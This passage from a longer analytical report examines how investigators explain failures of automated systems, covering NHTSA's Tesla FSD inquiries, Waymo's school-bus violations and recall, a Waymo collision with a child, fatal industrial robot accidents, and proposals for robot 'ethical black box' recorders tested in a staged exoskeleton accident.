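Tesla's main defence is that FSD is built to work with a driver. It classifies FSD as a Level 2 driver-assistance system, and NHTSA agrees that the driver remains responsible at all times. On this view, a missed traffic light is a known kind of limitation that the driver is there to catch, and braking by the driver is always one answer to the fifth question. The argument is strong when an error develops slowly and visibly, such as when a car fails to slow for a light that has been red for some time. It is much weaker when the car moves off from a standstill or changes into an oncoming lane with little notice. NHTSA is therefore focusing on whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres leave drivers enough time to supervise it.

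Tesla's publicity also weakens the argument. In April 2024, Tesla told NHTSA staff that it tells drivers to stay vigilant in its manual, on the screen and in its instructional video. A month later, NHTSA replied by email that the company had been reposting videos of disengaged drivers. In the July 2026 letter, NHTSA listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asked whether each was accurate. Tesla does state in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

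Tesla also has an argument for using only cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* quotes messages in which Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. But he said that no such radar existed when Tesla made the change, and that ordinary radar now added more noise than information. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, disputes this and thinks the "Radar Saves Us" document "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own analysis of what cameras miss. The title is weak evidence for that, and Lambert acknowledges that he does not know what is in it. The Key Largo crash is also a reason for caution about radar, which helps only if the car brakes in response to what it detects. The car in that crash never braked for a parked vehicle that, according to the plaintiffs, its radar had detected in time.

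Tesla claims confidentiality for much of what it has sent NHTSA. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) relies on the exemption for commercial information in US freedom-of-information law. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one later response has no public version because Tesla claims confidentiality for all of it. NHTSA can still read the material. Competitors could certainly learn from Tesla's thresholds and training data, but confidentiality also prevents outside engineers from checking Tesla's estimate about the three crashes and other developers from learning from the failures.

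### Where the inquiries stand

Tesla has needed much more time than NHTSA first allowed. The answers to the December letter were due on January 19, 2026. That month, Tesla reported that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day, and that it could then process about ten incidents a week. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) reports that Tesla also complained that the deadline fell just after the holidays and overlapped with two other large requests. According to NHTSA, Tesla still had to convert vehicle logs, crash-recorder files and video into a readable format in February. In early March, NHTSA agreed to limit the requests about tests and design changes to FSD (Supervised), leaving out the earlier FSD (Beta).

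The crash timelines came last. NHTSA agreed on March 20 that Tesla would supply "agreed upon data" for incidents where it was available and a written narrative for the others. The final instalment was due on April 17. For some crashes, NHTSA may therefore have only Tesla's account of what the software registered and planned, with no data to check it against.

In the visibility inquiry, Tesla's response to the July letter was due August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the 24 requests, including the one for annotated video and planned paths. The extension did not cover the requests about the degradation software's training data and logic.

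As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed either inquiry or obtained a recall through one. The preliminary evaluation of poor visibility took 17 months, against the agency's target of eight, and the one on traffic violations has also exceeded that target. NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, so it would first have to upgrade the traffic-violation inquiry. Tesla could start a recall voluntarily at any time.

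## Waymo near schools, 2025–2026: repeated violations after a recall, and a collision with a child

Waymo recalled its software while NHTSA's two inquiries into Tesla's Full Self-Driving were still open. The recall came less than two months after NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Waymo's robotaxis behaved around school buses. Waymo described the fault in some detail, but its cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the recall.

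An American school bus that is loading or unloading children flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on the driver's side. Approaching drivers must stop and stay stopped.

### From Atlanta to the recall

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued down the other side. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency learned of the incident from a media report and opened an inquiry on October 17. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened already.

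Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded the violations. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated November 20, the city's school district, Austin ISD, told Waymo that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove on just after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Five came after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that software updates were in place.

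The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school travel hours. Four days later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would do so, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused to pause, according to Shepardson (2026) in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*. A pause would have prevented further violations during those hours without anyone having to understand the software. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman suggests similar stopgaps, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

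The recall Waymo filed on December 10 covered 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation. Waymo's software has features to keep its cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In a release dated August 20, 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

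This explanation answers several of the five questions. The software registered the bus, the vehicle moved because of a rule against blocking others, and the behaviour came from a change to the prediction method. The rule was older than the violations, and Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the new release. Both the rule and the new predictions therefore seem to have been necessary for the behaviour, as investigators expect causes to be.

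Waymo does not explain why its new prediction method treated a stationary bus as if it were about to move, whether a neural network made that prediction, or why tests before the release missed the problem. The recall form's separate field for the cause is blank.

Waymo installed the update between November 5 and 17. As Waymo describes it, the software should no longer prioritize moving out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. A car may still wrongly predict that it is blocking the bus, but it should not act on that prediction. This is a sensible quick repair because it should work whatever caused the wrong prediction. But the same wrong prediction could still send a car forward in a situation the new priority does not cover. Waymo also mentions other "enhancements" around school buses without describing them, so it may have corrected more.

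The cause Waymo gave may not explain every incident. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all from September 25 to November 14, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by November 20. Some of the additional violations may not have led to a citation. Atlanta's count starts in May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), three months before the release that Waymo blames. Any violations from before the release would need a different explanation.

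Some cars did not receive the update until November 17, so the five Austin violations after Waymo's letter do not prove that the update failed. The delay does not explain the violations that Austin recorded in December and January.

### January 12, 2026: a wrong answer from a human

One of these later violations involved a human as well as the software, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

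At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed in the lane between the Waymo and the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the Waymo's right, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

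The NTSB has not determined a cause, although the trade magazine School Bus Fleet headlined its story *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The agent's error would explain only part of what happened.

The car had already stopped, so investigators need to find out why it was unsure about the bus. The three cars in the lane between them may have blocked its view of the lights and stop arms. The strobing lights may have looked different from those in its training data. Or the software may have treated the other drivers' behaviour as evidence that the bus was not loading. Shepardson reports that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. Waymo had collected data on the district's buses in December, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and Waymo's statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after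 Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* mentions "various light patterns and conditions". That suggests Waymo's engineers suspected the lights, but more pictures of strobing lights would not help if the problem was a blocked view.

The agent's mistake may also have had an ordinary cause. A video frame can capture a flashing light while it is off, and a delayed or compressed picture makes the signal easier to misread. The prompt also combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "No" could have been an answer to either. The agent may also have assumed that traffic was free to go because several cars had just driven past.

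Investigators can choose between these explanations only if they have the images the agent saw and know how long the agent had to answer. A month earlier, NHTSA had requested all video of remote assistance in such incidents in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It also asked how Waymo designs the agents' interface and under what criteria a car or an agent may decide to pass a stopped bus. A Senate investigation has since raised concerns about the industry's use of remote assistance workers, according to School Bus Fleet.

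The hardest part to explain is why a "No" from an agent in Michigan outweighed whatever the car's own sensors showed. Suppose the software put the chance that the signals were active at 70%, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. If the software treats its own estimate and the agent's answer as independent evidence, a "No" cuts the chance to just under 5%. If the software had been 99.9% sure the signals were active, the same "No" would have left it about 95% sure, and the car should have stayed where it was.

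These figures are invented. Investigators need the car's actual estimate before the reply arrived, and they need to know how the software used the reply. If the software replaced the car's estimate with the agent's answer, the design is at fault, because a single wrong click could override a clear view of a stop arm. If it combined the two and the car was unsure, the weakness is more in how the car perceived the bus. Engineers would also have to decide whether a 5% chance of driving past children is low enough for the car to move at all, when waiting does so little harm.

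The December remedy probably could not have helped, because it keeps a car stopped for a bus with active signals, and the car had just received an answer that no signals were active.

### Rarer, or gone?

When a fault recurs, investigators have to find out, besides explaining each incident, whether the incidents share a mechanism and whether an update removed that mechanism or only made it rarer. A single mechanism is unlikely here, because the car in the January incident moved off after a remote answer, and Waymo's explanation for the recall involves no such answer.

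NHTSA took up these questions in the recall query it opened on November 6, 2026. The agency will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents, Claims Journal reports. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes NHTSA's filing as stating that "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified happened after November 17, 2025. The filing keeps the total confidential.

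The update may have prevented many violations, even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and schools have been open for more than 30 weeks since. If the cars met school buses equally often in both periods, most incidents would fall after the update unless the weekly rate had dropped by about 70% or more.

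Violations in Austin seem to have become less frequent. The school district's count rose from 19 on November 20 to 23 by late January, four more in roughly six weeks of school. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, about nine would have been expected, and the probability of four or fewer would have been between 5% and 6%. The NTSB later added a violation on March 25 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

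Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation. Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relies on bystanders. The first event that Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to a citation.

Counting violations is also a slow way to show that a fault is gone. If cars originally drove past one in every 500 stopped school buses, it would take 1,500 encounters without a violation to rule out that rate with 95% confidence, and 15,000 to rule out a rate ten times lower. This calculation requires knowing how many times the cars encountered a stopped school bus, which NHTSA asked Waymo to report for each vehicle.

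Investigators who know the mechanism have a quicker test. A car may classify itself as blocking a bus far more often than it commits a violation, so engineers could search the logs for those cases and check what happened next.

| What the log shows after the update | Likely meaning | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The software concludes that it is blocking the bus, and the car moves | The update does not work in every case | The new priority for staying stopped |
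| The software concludes that it is blocking the bus, and the car stays | The update works, but the wrong prediction remains | The prediction method |
| The software draws no such conclusion, and the car moves | Another mechanism is responsible | Depends on the cause, such as perception or remote assistance |

This test works only if the logged conclusion causes the car's action rather than merely accompanying it. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo to briefly explain the software's decision-making in each incident. Where video did not make the behaviour "fully interpretable", NHTSA also asked for views of the perception, planning or other elements that had "influenced" the decision. Waymo can provide those views only if it knows which elements influenced the decision.

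Koopman asks whether the behaviour was old or new, and finds both answers troubling. If it was old, Waymo either failed to notice it or failed to act. If a new release created it, then the millions of miles earlier releases drove safely did not predict how this one would behave around school buses. He would also expect an end-to-end system to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules, though he does not claim that this caused the violations. The recall report mentions predictions and a separate judgement about blocking other vehicles, which suggests that Waymo's software still has some named steps.

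Every Waymo on the same software release can also make the same mistake until engineers change the software, and a good repair corrects them all at once. A district official named Pickford told The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning", and that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket. Waymo paid its tickets on time, but that did not change the software.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, is confident that its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars commit perhaps ten times as many violations as human drivers. Austin recorded thousands of violations that school year, nearly all by humans, but there are far more human drivers. Neither claim can be checked without knowing how often Waymo's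 cars and human drivers encounter school buses.

The problem may extend beyond school buses. In late November 2026, Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Talk1370 also mentions Waymos driving past lowered railway crossing arms. A stop arm, a raised hand and a crossing arm are all temporary signals to stop, so a shared weakness is plausible, though three unrelated faults could produce the same behavior.

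### Santa Monica: comparison with a modelled human

On January 23, 2026, the day the NTSB opened its school-bus investigation, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Publicly defending the car, the company said that a fully attentive human driver, as simulated by its model, would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to Education Week.

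NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), another preliminary account, confirms the 17 mph speed and the braking but gives no impact speed. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign, ran between her car and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead of it, and crossed into the Waymo's lane. The Waymo stopped almost immediately after hitting her. A remote assistance agent called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb, so it did not repeat the Cruise car's mistake in San Francisco.

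A model of this kind calculates impact speed mainly from the approach speed *v*, the distance *d* to the child when she becomes a visible hazard, the driver's response time *t*, and the deceleration *a*. The car travels *vt* before braking, which leaves *d* − *vt* for slowing down. The square of the impact speed is *v*² − 2*a*(*d* − *vt*). If that is zero or negative, the car stops in time.

Waymo's two figures imply a small difference in timing. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car slows from 17 to 14 mph in 1.3 metres and from 17 to 6 mph in 3.6 metres. At 17 mph, it covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds. A modelled driver who responded 0.3 seconds sooner would therefore have matched the Waymo, and one who responded 0.2 seconds later would have hit the girl at the full 17 mph.

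The result therefore depends heavily on the moment from which the modeller times the driver's response. That could be when the girl's head first shows above a bonnet, when she enters the lane, or earlier, when a driver sees parents' cars queuing outside a school. Official descriptions also differ. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes her running from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB describes her leaving a car in a queue.

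The approach speed matters even more, and the comparison appears to use the car's speed of 17 mph for the human too. If the modelled driver took 0.8 seconds to respond, and the distance and braking stayed the same, they would have hit the child at about 9 mph when approaching at 15 mph, and stopped in time when approaching at 12 mph. A human with slower reactions than the Waymo could therefore have done better by driving past the queue more slowly.

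The speed limit does not determine whether 17 mph was reasonable. The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. The Waymo could have obeyed both limits by accelerating gently after it left the slower zone, but the NTSB has not published its speed in the 15 mph zone.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised "appropriate caution", given the school, the drop-off hour and the children nearby. That depends on how a careful driver would act before anyone runs into the road, which Waymo's comparison does not address. Koopman criticised Exponent's report on the Cruise crash on similar grounds.

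The comparison is still useful for judging the emergency response. If Waymo's figures are right, its software reacted faster than an attentive person would have, and many drivers are not attentive. But the comparison can't show whether the car had a fault, because a faulty car can still outperform the modelled human, and one working as its engineers intended can do worse. It estimates what another driver would have done, so it doesn't explain why this car approached at 17 mph.

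The girl came from the car's left, and the car hit her near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width. If the car had arrived a few tenths of a second later, it might have missed her.

As of early December 2026, the NTSB does not appear to have determined a probable cause for this crash or the school-bus violations. To answer NHTSA's question about caution, Waymo would have to disclose the speed its software targets beside a line of cars dropping off children, and whether a written rule or a trained network sets that speed.

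## Industrial robots: workplace investigations and staged accidents

Investigators of factory accidents have seldom had to ask whether a written rule or a trained network moved the machine, because most industrial robots repeat a program that engineers wrote. When one hits somebody, it usually moved because of the program, a sensor reading or the position of a switch.

### A death on a welding line

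Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died on July 7, 2015, at Ventra Ionia, a Michigan factory where robots welded trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. Judge Hala Jarbou of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan gave a detailed account in her 2021 opinion in the lawsuit that followed, *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*.

The engineering firm Prodomax had divided the line into six enclosed zones separated by walls that slid up and down. Robots in zone 130 placed parts in fixtures in zone 140, robots in zone 140 welded them, and a robot in zone 150 lifted them out. During production the walls stayed partly lowered so that the robots could pass parts between zones. To enter a zone, a technician had to press a button at its door and wait for a green light. The button stopped the robots in that zone and raised its walls, while the other zones kept working.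 The technician then had to put a lock on the open door so that nobody could close it and restart the robots, a step known as lockout.

That day the zone 150 robot reached over the wall for a misaligned part, could not pull it free, and stopped with its arm lying across the wall. Holbrook went into zone 150 and picked up the robot's teach pendant, a wired handset for moving it manually. She then climbed over the wall into zone 140 instead of using that zone's door, the proper entrance. The stuck arm had kept the wall from rising, and it stood only 37 inches above a platform. Because she had not gone through the door, zone 140 still had power and the wall on its far side stayed down. A robot from zone 130 came in with a new part and crushed her head against the part already in the fixture. The welding robots then began to weld the new part and burned her face.

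Under the program, the zone 130 robots loaded a fixture only when sensors reported it empty. The sensors registered a part as missing if it shifted by four millimetres or merely rocked. Jarbou wrote that the sensors apparently gave a false "empty" reading after Holbrook had moved the stuck robot. She cited no recorded reading, so she probably inferred it from the program, because the robot came in only when a fixture read as empty. Investigators can infer a sensor reading from a robot's action in this way only if they know the rule the robot was following.

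The rest of the evidence did not explain why Holbrook climbed the wall. It included the state inspector's narrative, an accident investigation report, the lockout procedure, the purchase orders, a schematic of the revised line and sworn testimony from engineers and technicians.

It is also unclear whether the unloading robot was still in the welding zone when the loading robot entered. Michigan State University's *Case 404*, a summary of a death that matches Holbrook's in every important detail but does not name her, says that it was, and that the programming was supposed to keep the two robots from being there together. If this account is right, a second protection failed as well. In Jarbou's version, Holbrook had already moved the unloading robot out of the way, and the program may have worked exactly as its engineers intended. A time-stamped log of the robots' positions would have shown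 which account was correct.

The state's workplace safety agency, MIOSHA, didn't need to settle that question. It issued one serious citation, for not using lockout, and proposed a $7,000 fine, according to CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot*. Within hours of the death, engineers had reprogrammed the line so that opening any door shut down at least zones 130, 140 and 150 together. Holbrook had opened the door to zone 150, so that change would have stopped the robot that killed her, even with the sensors misreading the fixture.

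When her husband filed his lawsuit, it blamed a malfunctioning robot, according to Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death*. By 2021 the dispute was about the control program. Jarbou ruled that the program was part of a product under Michigan law, so the husband could challenge it only as a defective design, not as ordinary negligence. She let the design claims against Prodomax proceed because the company had built the walls partly to stop workers from climbing between zones, so it had plainly foreseen that they might.

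By the same reasoning, a trained network that moves a robot would probably count as part of the product, but proving a defect in it could be harder. Holbrook's husband could point to a specific alternative, one large shutdown zone instead of several small ones, and the company had shown that it was feasible by adopting it. A claimant who blamed a network would have to show what the robot would have done if the network had been trained differently.

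### A man carrying a box

On the evening of November 7, 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, seized a man and pressed him against a conveyor belt, fatally injuring his head and chest. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and was checking the machine, which stacked boxes of peppers on pallets. The first reports attributed his death to a perception error, as in the Asia Business Daily headline *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*.

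Police soon rejected that explanation. Security camera footage indicated that the man had moved near the robot holding a box, which probably triggered the robot. An officer said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box", because the machine was too simple for that, according to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023).

The two explanations call for different repairs. If the sensor detected the box he was holding, its reading was correct, and a more accurate box sensor would not have helped. The robot needed a separate way to detect people, or a guard that kept them out of its reach. If the sensor gave a false reading, it needed repair as well. That possibility was worth checking because the company had postponed the test over reported sensor problems, according to The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death*.

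Early in the investigation, police thought human error was more likely than a fault in the machine (Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*), though they were still looking for defects. "Human error" does not explain why the robot could grab a man standing within its reach. He may have needed the robot switched on to test the sensor, in which case he could not have followed the usual advice to cut the power first.

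The officer knew how little the machine could do, so he could quickly dismiss the theory that it had mistaken a person for a box. With a robot that used a neural network to find boxes in camera images, the theory would be plausible, and security camera footage could not rule it out.

### Counting the deaths

Published totals of robot accidents depend heavily on the search method. Around 2020, Winfield and colleagues searched OSHA's online accident records, which go back to 1984, for the keyword "robot" and found 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal. NIOSH counted 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, more than twice as many in a shorter period, so the keyword search must miss many deaths or rely on a narrower definition of a robot. The keyword search also returns irrelevant deaths. OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, a more recent list from the same keyword, includes an employee who died of natural causes.

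The injury counts are less reliable. Two-thirds of the accidents in that 2020 search were fatal, but a Finnish study cited by Winfield and colleagues found that only three of 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines between 1989 and 2006 were fatal. OSHA's records probably leave out most of the accidents that people survived, since accidents with American robots are unlikely to be five times as deadly. None of these totals separates robots with fixed programs from robots with learned policies.

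The Finnish study is more useful for its circumstances than for its numbers. Only about 20% of the accidents happened while the robot was running automatically without a disturbance, and many happened while someone was troubleshooting. Typically the robot made a movement that the worker did not expect. American cases fit that pattern from the start. On the day in 1979 when a robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant, the automated inventory system had a fault, according to Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*. Three later deaths also happened around maintenance or restarts:

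- In 2018, a 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor, asked the operator to restart the robots, watched two complete cycles and stepped in during the third (The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*).
- In December 2024, sensors at the entrance stopped a robot when an 18-year-old went in to clean a sensor. A coworker who did not know he was inside reset it from the control panel (SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*).
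- In a second Michigan case, coworkers found the gate closed behind the victim, the interlock key in place and the controls set to automatic. He had not put his own lock on the key, according to Michigan State University.

In deaths like these, the robot moved because somebody restarted it or because its cycle reached the next step. Investigators establish which by checking gates, keys, locks and mode switches and asking who touched them. They then spend most of their effort on why a person was inside the robot's enclosure.

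### When nobody wrote the movement

As of early December 2026, it is hard to find a public investigation of an injury caused by a learned manipulation policy, which controls a robot's arm or hand. There may still be too few such robots, or companies may be settling the cases privately. The difference such a policy would make is easiest to see by imagining one at Ventra Ionia, where a vision-language-action model would load the fixtures using camera images and the instruction "put a hitch in each empty fixture".

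| Question | The fixed program in 2015 | The same cell with a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The loading robot brought in a part while Holbrook was at the fixture | The same evidence would answer this |
| What did the system register? | "Fixture empty", apparently wrongly | Images and activations, perhaps with no signal for "empty" |
| Why did it act as it did? | The program sent a part to any fixture that read as empty | The network computed a movement, and nobody wrote the rule |
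| Where did the behaviour come from? | Very sensitive sensors and a separate shutdown for each zone | The recorded examples and the training |
| What would have prevented it? | Lockout, or a shutdown covering all three zones | Lockout, or a shutdown covering all three zones |

A learned policy causes investigators the most difficulty in the second and third rows. In 2015, the loading robot's arrival was evidence of what the sensors had reported, because only one reading could send it. Investigators can't make that inference with a learned policy. The network might have treated the fixture as empty, or it might have recognised the part and reached in anyway because the robot in its training examples always kept going. Some policies also use random numbers to choose a movement, so the same images may not produce the same reach twice.

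The fourth row also changes. Engineers commonly train these policies on recordings of people guiding a robot through a task. If none of the recordings shows a person leaning over a fixture, nobody can predict from them what the policy will do when someone does.

A learned policy might still have saved Holbrook. The sensors that controlled loading checked for parts and could not represent a person, but a camera would probably have had her in view. The policy could have learned to stop for people without anyone writing a rule for it. But an investigator could not assume that it had learned this, and a manufacturer could not show it by pointing to a line of code.

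### Stops that ignore the reasons

The last row of the table is the same in both columns, and many safety engineers would say it is the only row that matters for prevention. A robot can crush someone only if it is moving and the person is within reach. A fence keeps people out, and a door switch or light curtain cuts the power when someone enters. These devices should work whether the software that chooses the robot's movements is a short program or a large neural network, as long as they are safety-rated (built to a tested level of reliability) and separate from that software.

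The industrial cases support this argument fairly well. The repair at Ventra Ionia would have saved a life even though it did not address the cause of the false reading. A better explanation of the fixture sensors would have been a poor substitute for shutting down the neighbouring zones.

They also show where barriers fail. Holbrook climbed over one, and the 2024 victim's coworker cancelled a stop that had worked correctly. These failures are a reason to improve barriers, for example with a reset button that works only from a place with a full view of the cell, but they give little reason to study the policy.

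The argument weakens when people and robots have to share a space, as with the newer machines that Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019), in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*, contrast with robots in cages. Without a fence, a safety controller can stop the arm whenever a person comes too close. The distance it needs is roughly

*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *d*

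where *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the arm's speed, *t*ᵣ the controller's reaction time, *t*ₛ the time the arm takes to stop and *d* the distance it travels while stopping. Suppose that a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the arm moves at 1 metre per second, the controller reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm stops in another 0.4 seconds, over 0.2 metres. The arm must then start to stop when the person is 1.1 metres away. Slowing the arm to a quarter of that speed, with equally hard braking, reduces the distance to about 36 centimetres. Even that is too far for a robot that hands someone a cup.

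Designers of such robots have to allow contact and limit its force instead. A gentle push is harmless from a padded gripper but not from one that is holding a knife or a pan of hot oil. The right limit therefore depends on what the robot is holding, and the safety controller may have to get that information from the same learned perception that the policy used to choose the movement. If so, the safeguard is no longer independent of the policy, and a perception error affects both.

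Stopping may also be dangerous, because a two-legged robot that loses power can fall on someone. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, reports that researchers are working on control that copes with hardware failures and falls, but that safety standards lag behind the technology. Some harm comes from a robot doing too little. In Winfield and colleagues' invented case, the assistance robot failed to raise the alarm after Rose fell, and an emergency stop could not have helped her.

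With independent safeguards, preventing crushing injuries inside a fence therefore depends little on why the policy acts as it does. The safeguards help much less with a robot in a kitchen, where an ordinary movement at a permitted speed may be dangerous because it happens at the wrong moment.

### A flight recorder for robots

Robots in homes and hospitals also lack an established investigator. Winfield and colleagues noted in 2020 that these robots had no equivalent of the air accident agencies, and doubted that Britain's workplace and care regulators had the expertise to investigate. RoboTIPS, a five-year British research project, set out to develop a method for investigating such accidents and a recorder to supply the evidence.

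Winfield and Jirotka had proposed the recorder in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They called it ethical because they thought it would be irresponsible to deploy social robots, those that deal directly with people, without one. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) describes the project's first draft of a standard for the recorder. The recorder holds one record that identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person, an index record, and a long series of "robot data" records. When the memory is full, new robot data overwrite the oldest. A robot data record can contain commanded and actual motor positions, sensor readings, camera frames, sound, user commands, and a code for the robot's decision with a reason in words.

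In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot turns left, and the recorder stores the reason "obstacle detected". Two of the robot's eight infrared sensors gave higher readings than the rest, so an investigator could check the reason against those readings. Investigators of learned systems would like to have this kind of answer to the third question.

The first of two difficulties is that the draft requires very little. Motor positions, sensor readings and decisions are all optional in a robot data record, and a recorder that stores a decision may still leave the reason blank. A manufacturer could apparently comply while storing little more than times and checksums. The suggested rates are also low, at one record every two seconds for motors and short-range sensors and one camera frame every ten seconds. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels two metres between motor records. Even before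 its recent revision, the American rule for car crash recorders required two speed readings a second.

The second difficulty is where the reason comes from. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield describes the field as the "high-level reason" for a decision, such as avoiding an obstacle on the right. A programmer who writes a rule for avoiding obstacles can make it store that phrase whenever it runs. A learned policy has no such rule. Its developers could train the network to output a reason as well, but that reason might have no effect on the movement, just as a traffic-light label can appear on a car's screen without affecting its path.

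*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) was more optimistic, arguing that a record of the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". That is plausible for the robots it discusses, which have a separate "ethical governor" whose states have known meanings. The internal states of a learned policy are activations. A recorder could store them in the draft standard's free field for manufacturers, but someone would still have to work out what they mean.

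### Two accidents with an exoskeleton

The project tested its methods by staging accidents. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes plans for one in which an actor would play an 85-year-old woman found on the floor of her flat. The neighbour and the paramedic would not know in advance what they would find, so their testimony would be realistically patchy.

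*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise held in February 2024 with a real robot, an exoskeleton made by Tribonix. The 6.2-kilogram powered frame is worn on the arms and bends and straightens the wearer's elbows to help with lifting. Sensors on the upper arms detect the muscles' electrical activity, which the controller uses to determine when to drive the elbow motors.

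The recorder stored 12 values once a second:

- muscle activity in the left and right biceps and triceps;
- the signals that switched on the left and right elbow motors;
- the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

In the story, a warehouse worker called Paul wears the exoskeleton to shelve boxes while Mike supervises. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. He accuses Paul of using the machine's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and carries on working alone. A box falls on his face, and he says afterwards that the exoskeleton stopped him from raising his hands to protect himself.

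Volunteers played the parts, and only the one playing Paul knew the whole story. Two more volunteers arrived afterwards as investigators, knowing only the type of robot involved. They inspected the scene, interviewed everyone, including a representative of the manufacturer, and then read the log. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had co-written the project's investigation framework, so the team was not completely independent of the project. Winkle and colleagues had intended to keep project researchers off the investigation team in the care-robot exercise.

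The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike during the scuffle. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which was evidence that he had not. But they had low confidence in this because an unplanned fault had kept the recorder from storing any muscle data that day. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, which appears to be an earlier draft by Winfield, Webb and colleagues, called the confidence "reasonable" on the same evidence.

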